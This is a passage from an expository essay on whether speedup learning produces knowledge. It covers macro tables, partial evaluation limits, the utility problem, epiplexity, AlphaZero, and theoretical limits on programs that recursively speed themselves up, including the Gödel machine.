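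The method also depends on a property of these puzzles. When the cube is twisted, each piece's new position depends only on its old one, so one macro works however the remaining pieces are scrambled. In the Eight Puzzle, a tile's movement also depends on where the gap is. The table still works if the program places the gap first, because it then knows where the gap is at every later stage. Korf calls this weaker property serial decomposability, meaning that the pieces can be ordered so that each move's effect on a piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. Without any such property, the first column alone might need a different macro for every position of the whole puzzle.

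All of this follows from the rules of the puzzle, so with unlimited time, Korf's program could have solved every position without learning any macros.

### The limit on partial evaluation

Some methods of improving programs cannot change how their running time grows. Neil Jones, a computer scientist who worked on partial evaluation, asked whether its basic techniques could ever give more than a linear speedup. A speedup is linear if, once the input known in advance is fixed, the old running time is at most some constant times the new one, however large the rest of the input gets.

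Andersen and Gomard (1992), in *Speedup Analysis in Partial Evaluation*, gave the answer, which is no. The proof is short. Suppose that partial evaluation finishes after K steps. When the original program runs, some of its steps depend only on the known input, and the partial evaluator can carry these out in advance. The others have to wait for the rest of the input. The partial evaluator works no faster than the program itself, so the program can never take more than K − 1 advance steps in a row. Write A for the total time the program spends on advance steps and W for the time it spends on steps that have to wait. Then A is at most (K − 1)W, and the specialised program needs only W, so

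speedup = (A + W) / W ≤ K.

The number K does not depend on the rest of the input, so the speedup cannot keep growing as that input grows.

The speedup factor K can depend on the known input, though, which can make the gain look larger than linear. A simple program that looks for a pattern of m letters in a text of n letters takes time proportional to m × n. Specialising one such program to its pattern made the time proportional to n. The speedup grows with the length of the pattern, but for any one pattern it is a constant factor. Measured gains are often modest. C-Mix, a partial evaluator for part of the C language, made a program that splits text into tokens 1.7 times faster and an interpreter for a small language 6.8 times faster.

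The theorem requires that the partial evaluation finish and that every step of the program take the same time. It also requires limits on the partial evaluator, which may calculate with known values, make separate copies of parts of the program for different known values, and join or unfold pieces of code. The partial evaluator must not discard unnecessary calculations, merge repeated ones or store results for reuse.

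Storing results makes a particularly large difference. The Fibonacci numbers begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and each later one is the sum of the two before it. A program that applies this definition literally makes 2,692,537 function calls to find the thirtieth number after the initial 0, because it repeatedly recomputes the same smaller numbers. If it stores each number when it first computes it, it needs 29 additions.

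The linear limit need not apply to explanation-based learning, despite Van Harmelen and Bundy's equivalence. The theorem covers simple programs that go from one instruction to the next, not programs that search for proofs and can abandon a line of reasoning when a stored rule makes it unnecessary. A learned rule can save an exponential amount of this search, as Korf's macros do.

### What counts as successful speedup learning

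In *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* (1996), Tadepalli and Natarajan require speedup learning to produce a program whose worst-case running time grows more slowly than that of a brute-force search, so gains from faster hardware or routine compiler improvements don't count. They consider only problems for which brute force takes exponential time and the learned program takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The learning itself must also take polynomial time and use a polynomial number of examples.

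The program is learned from random problems that a teacher, either a person or a search program, has solved. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must reproduce the teacher's solutions on all but a fraction ε of problems. It may therefore fail on problems that brute force would eventually solve, so a system must keep the brute-force method as a fallback to retain all its original answers.

This standard excludes some useful improvements. The speedup of Soar's program for configuring VAX computers, for example, would not count unless it kept growing with the size of the task. But a weaker standard can let in methods that will not work on larger problems. One such method stores the solutions of past problems in a tree and searches only that tree. This reduces the search, but for puzzles like the Eight Puzzle, the tree grows exponentially, and so does the number of examples needed to build it.

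Since a brute-force solver can already determine the answers, Tadepalli and Natarajan use examples for two other purposes. Examples show which problems come up, and therefore which macros or rules are worth learning. They also provide solutions that the learner would otherwise have to find by a slow search. Dietterich's distinction applies here too, because a program that learns to recognise handwritten letters does need examples to determine the answers.

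One of their theorems applies to Korf's tables. The learner is given the order in which to place the pieces. It takes each of the teacher's solutions and cuts it at the first point where the first piece is in place, then at the first point where the first two are, and so on. Each section between two cuts is a macro, and the learner stores it in the table if that entry is still empty. If there are n pieces with v possible positions each, the number of examples that suffices is

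m = (1/ε)(nv ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

This is the formula Dietterich used for learning from examples, with |H| equal to 2^(nv). The table has at most nv entries, and the learner has either found each one or not, so there are at most 2^(nv) possible tables.

The theorem requires the puzzle to be serially decomposable in the given order, with a single goal position that the program can still reach after any move from a solvable position. The number of positions per piece may grow only polynomially with problem size. All of the teacher's solutions must come from one table, and no macro may continue after it has achieved its subgoal. A teacher who always gave the shortest solution would almost certainly violate the one-table condition, because the shortest solutions to different problems would rarely fit into the same table.

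For the Eight Puzzle, with n and v both 9, the formula gives 585 examples for 90% accuracy with 90% confidence. Counting only the 35 macros that involve moves reduces this to 266. In practice, after only 40 examples, the program solved an average of 98.7% of test problems across 50 different training sets.

Tadepalli and Natarajan use the theorem to explain why Soar did well on the Eight Puzzle. Soar's goals were to place the gap, then the gap and tile 1, then the gap and tiles 1 and 2, and so on, which gave it a suitable order in advance. They warn that without such an order, chunking might not settle on a small number of macros. Finding one automatically is also hard, and even deciding whether a puzzle has one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The order follows from the rules, so supplying it adds nothing at the knowledge level, but it spares the program a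 search that might be as hard as the original problem.

### When learned rules slow a program down

A stored rule has a cost, because the program has to check whether it applies. The check uses up time at every decision, while the rule saves time only at the decisions where it is useful. The average gain per decision is

(how often the rule applies × time saved when it does) − time to check it.

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds but applies to only one decision in a hundred, so it saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision. If it takes 1 millisecond to check, it is worth keeping, but if it takes 3, the program would be faster without it. A program that stores every rule it can prove may accumulate thousands of such rules, each correct, and spend most of its time checking them.

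According to Tadepalli and Natarajan, results that Steven Minton published in 1990 and Oren Etzioni published in 1993 suggest that explanation-based learning can make a program much slower than it was before learning. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton studied it in Prodigy, a system that learns rules for controlling its own search. His remedy was to estimate the gain from each rule and drop the rules that took more time than they saved. Etzioni found that learning helped when Prodigy could find a short, nonrecursive proof that a choice was always good or always bad. Such proofs produce rules with few conditions, which are quick to check.

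Soar had the same trouble with what Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) called expensive chunks. The time to check a single chunk can grow exponentially with the number of its conditions. Suppose a chunk applies if there is a route of ten roads from one town to another, and three roads lead out of every town. To check the chunk, Soar might have to follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, which repeats the search the chunk was supposed to replace. Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting what a chunk's conditions can express. If each condition has to name a particular road, such as the one leading north, Soar has only one route of ten steps to check. But a chunk that names its roads covers only that route, so Soar may need many more chunks.

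Subramanian and Hunter proved in 1992 that adding one redundant rule to a set of logical rules can make finding proofs exponentially slower, even if the program can always prove or disprove the new rule in constant time. The rule adds another way to prove the same things. If a program used to have one option at each of 20 steps and now has two, it may have to explore 2²⁰, or about a million, paths instead of one. They also gave an example in which one redundant rule makes finding proofs exponentially faster. By the closure argument, neither rule changes what the program knows.

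No method can decide in every case whether learned rules will help. Tadepalli and Natarajan avoid the problem by limiting what a program may learn. A macro table has a fixed number of entries, and the program looks up one entry at a time, so adding macros never gives it more options to search through. Greiner and Jurisica's PALO and Gratch and DeJong's COMPOSER instead try many kinds of change to a program but keep only the ones that make it significantly faster on a sample of problems. The sample has to resemble the problems the program will meet later, and the program cannot work out from its domain theory which problems those will be.

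## Does a machine with limited computing time learn something by deducing it?

By Dietterich's test, Korf's program learned nothing about Rubik's Cube, even though its table of macros replaced a brute-force search that would have taken 700,000 years. The most serious objection to Dietterich's distinction is that the test doesn't account for how long an answer takes to compute.

By the same test, a chess grandmaster has gained no knowledge in years of study, which seems even stranger. Dietterich called this "very unsatisfying", because grandmasters seem to know more than novices who have only learned the rules.

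Better programming probably can't eliminate the problem. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that computing a perfect strategy for chess on an n × n board takes time exponential in n. The theorem does not cover the ordinary board, which has a fixed size, but nobody has found a fast way to compute perfect play there either.

### Splitting the grandmaster in two

Dietterich addressed this problem by splitting the grandmaster into a searcher that knows the rules and a store of patterns like those the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon described in 1973. Only the store grows with study, so only it learns at the knowledge level.

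This repair does separate learning from speed. A novice who suddenly thought a thousand times faster but remembered nothing from his games would see a few moves further ahead and win more often. His store of patterns would still be empty, unlike that of a player who wins more often because of years of study.

However, the test counts too many things as learning. Dietterich later noted that any simple memory unit passes it on its own. The grandmaster's store would pass even if it held only facts irrelevant to chess, such as the colour of each opponent's tie. To explain why the grandmaster wins, we need to know how the patterns improve his moves in the few minutes he has, and that depends on the whole player.

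The patterns are also more than copies of what the searcher could work out. Every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, while a pattern such as "rooks belong on open files" is a generalisation that is often right and sometimes wrong. It helps a player who can't search to the end of the game, but a player with unlimited time wouldn't need it.

A more direct repair would be to change the test, so that an observer works out what a player would do with a fixed number of computing steps per move. Dietterich gave systems unlimited time because he thought that observers who watch a system briefly tend to underestimate what it knows. Under a small limit, the grandmaster has learned a great deal since he was a novice, even though he and his novice self would play equally well with unlimited steps. The limit has to be in steps rather than seconds, or else installing a faster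 processor would count as learning.

### Knowing everything that follows

Logicians call the underlying difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka proposed that an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. Anything that follows from the agent's knowledge is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent knows that too. Dietterich's account has the same problem because it also uses possible worlds.

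For example, anyone who knows the rules of multiplication knows, in this sense, that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. They also know the prime factors of every 600-digit number, although much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to find them.

Hector Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, dealt with this by separating two kinds of belief. An agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which corresponds to Dietterich's deductive closure. Its explicit beliefs are the smaller set it actually holds. To define them, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", in which a sentence can be true, false, neither or both. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

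The stacking problem shows how this applies to a new chunk. Take three statements about objects a and b:

- W: a weighs less than b.
- L: a is lighter than b.
- S: it is safe to stack a on b.

The theory contains the rules "if W then L" and "if L then S", and a chunk would add "if W then S". A rule holds in a situation if its condition is false or its conclusion is true there. Suppose W is true and not false, L is both true and false, and S is neither true nor false. The rule "if W then L" holds because L is true, and "if L then S" holds because L is false. But "if W then S" does not hold, because W is not false and S is not true. An agent can therefore explicitly believe the theory without explicitly believing the chunk. Storing the chunk adds an explicit belief without changing the implicit ones.

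Some stored rules would not count as new even in this sense. Suppose the program already had the rule "if L then S" and stored the rule "if L and a is red, then S". Every situation that makes the first rule true also makes the second true, so the agent already believed the second rule explicitly.

Levesque showed that in his logic, if beliefs are in a suitable form, a program can quickly check whether one explicit belief follows from others, while every known method for ordinary implication can take exponential time. But his explanation of why people miss consequences is odd, because it depends on contradictory situations. Without these, an agent that explicitly believed W and "if W then L" would always believe L too. A novice overlooks a checkmate because he runs out of time or doesn't look, not because he thinks the king may be both attacked and not attacked.

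Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1988), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, offered a more flexible account in which each agent has a set of sentences that it is aware of. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. "Aware" can mean different things. For example, an agent might count as aware of only the sentences it can settle within a time limit.

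A program limited to one inference step cannot derive S from W with the original theory, because the derivation takes two steps. Once the program stores the chunk, it can derive S in one step, so the chunk produces a new explicit belief. If the limit is two steps, the chunk adds no new explicit belief. If "aware" instead means "stored in memory", every new rule counts as a new explicit belief, including the useless one about red objects.

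This explains the novice better than contradictory situations do. But whoever specifies the awareness set must already know what the agent can work out in the time available. In both logics, a chunk that saves one step and a table that saves 700,000 years add explicit beliefs, but neither logic measures how much the agent has learned.

### Measuring structure on a budget

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) defines epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

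Suppose we want to send someone a dataset x in as few bits as possible. We can send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then send x encoded using those probabilities. The program takes |P| bits and the encoded data takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A longer program reduces the total if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own extra length.

Let X be the data, treated as random, and let T be a limit on the program's running time. Among all programs that run within T, let P* be the one that minimises the expected total length

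|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The two parts of this shortest description are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

A thousand fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign heads and tails equal probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Epiplexity is high only if a long program predicts the data so much better than a short one that the bits saved in encoding the data exceed the program's extra length.

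Epiplexity is a property of the data and the time limit, not of a particular learner. We can use it to determine whether a chunk belongs in the best description of the problems Soar meets, but not whether Soar learned something when it stored the chunk. A chunk belongs in that description if it saves more bits than it takes to write down.

### Can computing create structure?

In classical information theory, a deterministic process adds almost no information to what its program and input already contain. Finzi and colleagues claim that such a process can create information, including structure, for an observer with limited computing time.

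Their proof concerns pseudorandom generators. A generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. No program that runs in polynomial time can tell this string from a truly random one, except with a tiny advantage ε. Writing U_k for the random seed, they prove that

H(G(U_k)) − H(U_k) > n − k − nε − c,

where H is time-bounded entropy for polynomial time and c is a constant. If a generator stretched 128 bits into a million, the increase would be close to 999,872 bits, provided that nε and c were small.

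To see why, suppose we use a fast program P to describe the generator's n-bit output. We flag every string that P describes in at most n − t bits, which are the strings P gives a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so we flag at most 2^(n−t) strings, and a truly random string is flagged with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output is flagged with probability at most 2^−t + ε, where ε is the most that any fast test can separate the output from a random string. Summing this bound over t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. P therefore needs almost n bits on average to describe the output, even though a short seed determines it.

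The proof assumes that such generators exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

A larger problem with using this result as evidence that deduction produces knowledge is that the generator increases time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that the observer can't predict. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output's epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it.

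They do have a theorem about epiplexity, which also assumes one-way functions. Suppose that a secret key of m bits determines a function F, and the data consist of a random input x followed by F(x). A program that contains the key can predict F(x) perfectly. There are fewer than 2m programs of at most log₂ m bits, and each can predict F(x) well for only a tiny fraction of keys, since otherwise it would break the encryption. If m is large enough, there must be a key for which none of these programs predicts well, so the best program for that key must be longer than log₂ m bits.

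This guarantees that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the guaranteed amount grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. Making the data a million times longer raises it by about 20 bits. The process that produces the data also contains the m-bit key, so the theorem does not show that computing created more structure than the programmer put in. Finzi and colleagues say it is likely, but do not prove, that the best model of some data can be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data, even if the model is allowed more time.

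### Three rows of cells

The experimental evidence for structure is better. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes only eight bits.

They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the units of text that such networks process. They estimated epiplexity from how the network's prediction error fell during training, since a network that keeps improving for a long time is learning a lot of structure.

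| Rule | A cell's new state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

With rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, so the row just moves 48 places to the right, apart from any effects at its ends. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results they couldn't distinguish from random ones. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, because its patterns move along the row and collide in regular ways.

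A program that knows the rule can compute any of these final rows with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. At the knowledge level, the three cases are alike, since the rule and the first row determine the last row. For a network that can't carry out all the steps, only rule 54 offers much to learn. The amounts to be learned are uncertain because Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with two methods whose results often differ severalfold, though both methods usually rank datasets in the same order.

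In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked out the rows in between. As the available computing grew, the direct approach did better at first, and epiplexity rose. Past a certain point, the step-by-step approach suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. This is probably because the network no longer needed a long list of facts about moving patterns once it had enough computing to apply a short rule 48 times. They expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where extra computing usually reveals more structure.

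Finzi and colleagues also found a case in chess where more structure went with better performance. They trained networks on records of games, putting the moves before the final board in one version and after it in the other. The moves determine the final board, so both versions contain the same information. But working out the moves from the board is harder, and the board-first version had higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first networks were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee an advantage on any particular task.

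### What AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is a clearer example than the grandmaster because it had no teachers, books or outside opponents. DeepMind's program started from the rules of chess, shogi and Go and trained a neural network by playing against itself. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero did not win by searching faster.

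By Dietterich's later test, AlphaZero as a whole is still a symbol-level learner if its random choices come from a formula and its search would eventually cover the whole game. In that case, it could have found the best moves without any training, given unlimited time. His repair works better here than for a person because AlphaZero's search procedure and network are separate. The network learned at the knowledge level from the results of the games. Researchers can also replace the trained network with an untrained one and measure how much worse the program plays. This comparison answers the objection about recording the colour of ties.

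AlphaZero's improvement in play is better evidence that it learned something than the size of its network. Finzi and colleagues argue that saying AlphaZero learned little or nothing misses the point, and they mention the megabytes of information in its network. But size is weak evidence, because an untrained network of the same design takes up just as much space. Finzi and colleagues also warn that storing a network's weights directly can greatly overstate the information in it.

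They also contrast AlphaZero's network, which has millions of adjustable numbers, with minimax, a short program that plays perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. The network is better with a moderate amount of computing, and minimax with an enormous amount. This resembles the rule 54 case, where a network replaced a long list of patterns with a short rule once it had enough time to apply the rule.

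A defender of Dietterich can therefore accept that AlphaZero learned a great deal. Dietterich's test concerns which answers a system could reach in principle, while epiplexity and the time-limited version of awareness concern which answers it can reach in limited computing time. The defender can consistently say that training put no new answers within AlphaZero's reach in principle but a vast number within its reach in practice. This reply seems right, though it means giving up the ordinary use of "knows", in which a grandmaster knows more than a novice.

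The two ideas also lead to different predictions. If the rules determine the answers, a chess program can save time by learning from human games, but it doesn't strictly need them. AlphaZero's success without human games fits this prediction. By the same reasoning, no amount of self-play will reveal that a particular opponent always falls for the same trap. This reasoning doesn't predict who will win a match or how much training a program needs to become good.

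The available computing time matters for those questions. A trained network should beat an untrained one when both have the same small number of steps per move, but its advantage should disappear if both can search to the end of the game. Training on the results of a calculation should help most when the calculation is too long to repeat but has regularities that a shorter one can use, as with rule 54.

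But a budget-based measure doesn't show whether what a system learned is true of the world. A network trained on a simulator with the wrong law of gravity could extract as much structure as one trained on a correct simulator. More computing would help it predict the simulator, but only an observation from outside the simulator could show that the law was wrong.

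## What happens when a program keeps speeding itself up?

A program that receives nothing from outside and improves only by running faster might accelerate without end if each version uses its extra speed to look for the next speedup. Sceptics call the idea that an AI system could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall wrote in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that attempts to build such a system had failed for half a century.

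Compilers show why a program's process of speeding itself up can stop almost immediately. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also tries to make those instructions fast. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself.

Let S be the source code of an optimising compiler. Someone first translates S with a crude compiler that does no optimising, which gives a slow but working optimising compiler, B₀. Running B₀ on S gives B₁, which does the same job faster. The obvious next step is to run B₁ on S. But B₀ and B₁ come from the same source code, so if they work correctly, they give the same output for every input:

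B₁(S) = B₀(S) = B₁.

The process has reached a fixed point, where repeating it changes nothing. *The magic mix* expresses this relation as an equation for building a compiler, in which the compiled compiler, run on its own source code, returns itself.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares the self-compiling compiler to a bad investor. The investor earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest each year. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% every year.

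An exception is a compiler with a time limit, which may stop before it has tried every optimisation it knows. A faster version could try more. Suppose that each version's speed is 1 + 0.2s, where s is the speed of the version that compiled it. Starting from 1, the speeds are 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on, and they never pass 1.25. Yampolskiy guesses at similar figures for a program that optimises its own code, with perhaps a 20% gain from the first application, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more. With k in place of 0.2, the limit is 1/(1 − k), and there is no limit if k is 1 or more, which means that each gain in speed leads to another at least as large.

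Speeding a program up once with its own output can still be worthwhile. PyPy is a version of Python that translates frequently used code into machine instructions while a program runs. Its developers build it with a large Python program. *A snake which bites its tail* (2010) reports that this program ran almost twice as fast on PyPy as on CPython, the standard version, though it used 8.3 GB of memory instead of 2.3 GB. Both builds should produce the same PyPy, so using the new copy for the next build would save no further time.

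### Partial evaluators applied to themselves

Partial evaluators seem more promising because applying one to itself produces a different kind of program each time. Yoshihiko Futamura described these self-applications in 1971, and researchers call them the Futamura projections.

They start from an interpreter, a program that takes another program and its input and carries out the program step by step. Write mix(p, s) for the program that a partial evaluator called mix produces when it specialises program p to known input s. Then:

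- mix(interpreter, source) is a compiled program. Williams and Perugini (2016), in *Revisiting the Futamura Projections*, use the example of a program in the C language that raises numbers to a power. Specialising a C interpreter to this program gives a machine-code program that does the same thing.
- mix(mix, interpreter) is a compiler. It is a version of mix that already contains the interpreter, so it only needs a source program.
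- mix(mix, mix) is a compiler generator. It takes any interpreter and returns a compiler.

Call the compiler generator cogen. By its definition, cogen(p) = mix(mix, p) for any program p. To see what comes next, we can give it mix:

cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen.

The compiler generator cogen returns itself when given the partial evaluator it was made from, so this process also ends in a fixed point. Williams and Perugini add that every compiler generator that reproduces itself this way can be made by applying a partial evaluator to itself. Giving cogen a different partial evaluator would produce a new compiler generator, but someone has to write that partial evaluator first.

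*Programs as Diagrams* (2022) suggests that if each projection gives a tenfold speedup, applying all three gives a thousandfold one. This seems misleading, because the gains apply to three different jobs: running a program, compiling it and generating the compiler. If each job takes a tenth of the time, the total time also falls to a tenth, not a thousandth.

The gain in running speed is also limited. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) gives a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of interpretation, so that the compiled program takes no longer than the original. Compiling the program this way again cannot remove that overhead a second time. For simple programs, Andersen and Gomard's linear limit also applies to each specialisation.

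A group in Copenhagen first carried out all three projections on a computer in 1985. Jones reports that generating compilers with cogen is much faster than running mix on itself each time. But Williams and Perugini consider the projections impractical with the self-applicable partial evaluators for C, Scheme and Prolog, partly because of their performance.

### A hundred days to the first doubling

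These programs stop because they run out of speedups. Suppose instead that a program always has another one to find. The first doubling of its speed takes 100 days, and each later doubling needs r times as much work as the one before. The program works twice as fast after each doubling, so doubling number n takes

100 × (r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ days.

| Doubling | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
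| Second | 50 days | 100 days | 150 days |
| Third | 25 days | 100 days | 225 days |
| Tenth | 0.2 days | 100 days | 3,844 days |
| First ten together | 199.8 days | 1,000 days | 11,333 days |

With r = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 days. With r = 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so the program's speed grows exponentially. With r = 3, the program still gets faster without limit, but the first ten doublings take 31 years.

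The value of r depends on how quickly speedups get harder to find. Suppose the program searches blindly, trying every possible change to its code in order of length. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. If each speedup takes one more bit to write down than the last, r is 2. If it takes two more bits, r is 4 and each search takes twice as long as the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the general version of this problem "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identifies it as the key issue for whether machine intelligence could accelerate.

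His chip example from 2008 is a case where r = 1. Computer chips double in speed after 18 months of research. Suppose the researchers are software running on the chips they design, and their tools speed up along with them. The next doubling takes another 18 months as they experience it, but only nine months by the calendar. If each doubling keeps taking half as much calendar time as the last, infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total.

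Yudkowsky tests the strength of this feedback by imagining that the researchers receive chips six doublings ahead of their own, which would make their research go 64 times as fast. If Intel's human engineers received computers from ten years in the future, he guesses that the next doubling might take them 17 months instead of 18. He stresses that the chip scenario is unrealistic, and that known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. An obstacle that required ten years of work would also still take the researchers ten years of subjective time, however fast they had become.

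He also thought steady progress was very unlikely. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" (accelerate explosively) when applied to itself. In the model, progress is steady only if r is exactly 2. If r is 1.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 days, and if it is 2.1, each doubling takes 5% longer than the last.

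The divide between values of r below and above 2 is sharp only if the doublings can go on for a very long time. The first ten doublings take about 800 days if r is 1.9, 1,000 days if it is 2, and about 1,260 days if it is 2.1. A program limited to ten doublings ends up 1,024 times as fast as it started, whatever r is, and then stops improving.

Speeding itself up doesn't change which answers the program can reach. Let A(n) be the set of answers it reaches within n steps. After the program doubles its speed k times, it takes 2ᵏn steps in the time that n steps used to take, so it reaches A(2ᵏn) instead of A(n). But the original program would also reach every answer in A(2ᵏn) if it kept running. With no time limit, both reach the union of all the sets A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on.

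If each speedup preserves the program's output, the program produces the same answers sooner but never produces new ones, even if its speed can double without limit. After ten doublings, an answer that would have taken 1,024 years takes one year. By Mahoney's bound, later versions of the program also contain little new information.

### Is there a fastest program?

How many more times a program can double its speed depends on the task. Selection sort needs 45 comparisons to sort ten numbers. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so a program that makes 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders, but ten numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders. Any program that sorts by comparing pairs of numbers therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, so a program that starts with selection sort can halve its comparisons only about once.

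Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. His speedup theorem applies to any measure of running time that meets two conditions, which Jones sets out. The time must be finite exactly when the program finishes, and there must be a procedure that checks whether a program finishes on a given input within a given time. Counting steps meets both conditions.

For any computable speedup, such as from t steps to log t steps, there is a yes-or-no problem with the following property: for every program that solves it, another program achieves at least this speedup on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so the problem has no fastest program.

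Blum's speedup theorem guarantees only that some problems allow endless speedups, and Blum constructed those problems for the purpose. On any one input, the speedups must eventually stop, because no program takes less than one step. Each new program may therefore be faster only on larger inputs. Blum also showed in 1971 that no general procedure can take any program for a problem and produce one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, so a self-improving program has no reliable way to find the faster programs.

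*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes Marcus Hutter's 2002 "fastest and shortest algorithm", which starts with a formal specification of a problem. The algorithm searches all possible proofs, in order of size, for programs that provably solve the problem for every input and have a proven limit on their running time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever program has the lowest proven limit for the current input.

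Hutter's program takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and running time can be proved, plus a constant. ε can be any number above zero, and the constant depends on the problem but not on the input. For large enough inputs, almost no provable speedup is left. But Schmidhuber describes the constants in such methods as typically far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee has no practical value for any input that a real computer will handle.

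The two theorems are compatible because Hutter's covers only programs with proofs. Suppose Hutter's program runs on one of Blum's problems. Blum's theorem guarantees that a vastly faster program exists. If that program had the required proof, Hutter's program would be nearly as fast on large inputs, which contradicts Blum's theorem. The faster program must therefore lack such a proof.

### The Gödel machine

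The proof searcher in Hutter's program can never improve itself. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical self-improving program, to remove this restriction. The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal, the resources its actions use, and whatever its designers know about its environment. The goal is a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

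While the problem-solving program runs, the searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

The machine switches to a replacement program when it finds a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so the proof shows that the machine should not wait. The proof also accounts for how the switch will affect later changes. In this sense, Schmidhuber proves that each switch is globally optimal, given the axioms and provided that they are consistent.

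Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, rather than going through the proofs one by one. It gives each program a share of the time equal to the program's probability, which halves with every extra bit of length. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so if that program generates the needed proof, the search takes roughly a million times as long as running it alone. Once the machine finds a useful rewrite of its own code, it may be able to reduce this factor.

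Many of its possible gains are purely deductive:

- It may prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the time needed to make the change. The proof can be easy, because the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the utility of each.
- It may change the order in which it tries proofs.
- It may add theorems it has proved to its axioms. This is what an explanation-based learner does when it stores a derived rule.

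By the closure argument, none of these changes adds to what follows from the machine's axioms.

Other gains depend on observation. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and has to search for hidden depots. It may be able to prove from its axioms that exploring has a higher expected reward than staying where it is. But if the axioms don't determine where the depots are, the robot can find them only by exploring.

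The machine has an instruction that turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem, which can support either kind of gain. If the memory holds the output of a program the machine has just run on data it already had, the initial state determined that output, so the instruction saves the work of proving it but adds nothing at the knowledge level. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output. If the memory instead holds a sensor reading, the machine gains new knowledge, in the form of a premise it could not have deduced.

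The machine also misses every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, including those whose proofs would take too long to find. If its axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can still lead it to adopt a harmful change.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement. They report that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, modifies its own code but relies on external benchmarks to judge the results. These benchmark tasks are input, so such a system can learn from them at the knowledge level even if it adopts only changes that make it faster.

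### Speed explosion or intelligence explosion?

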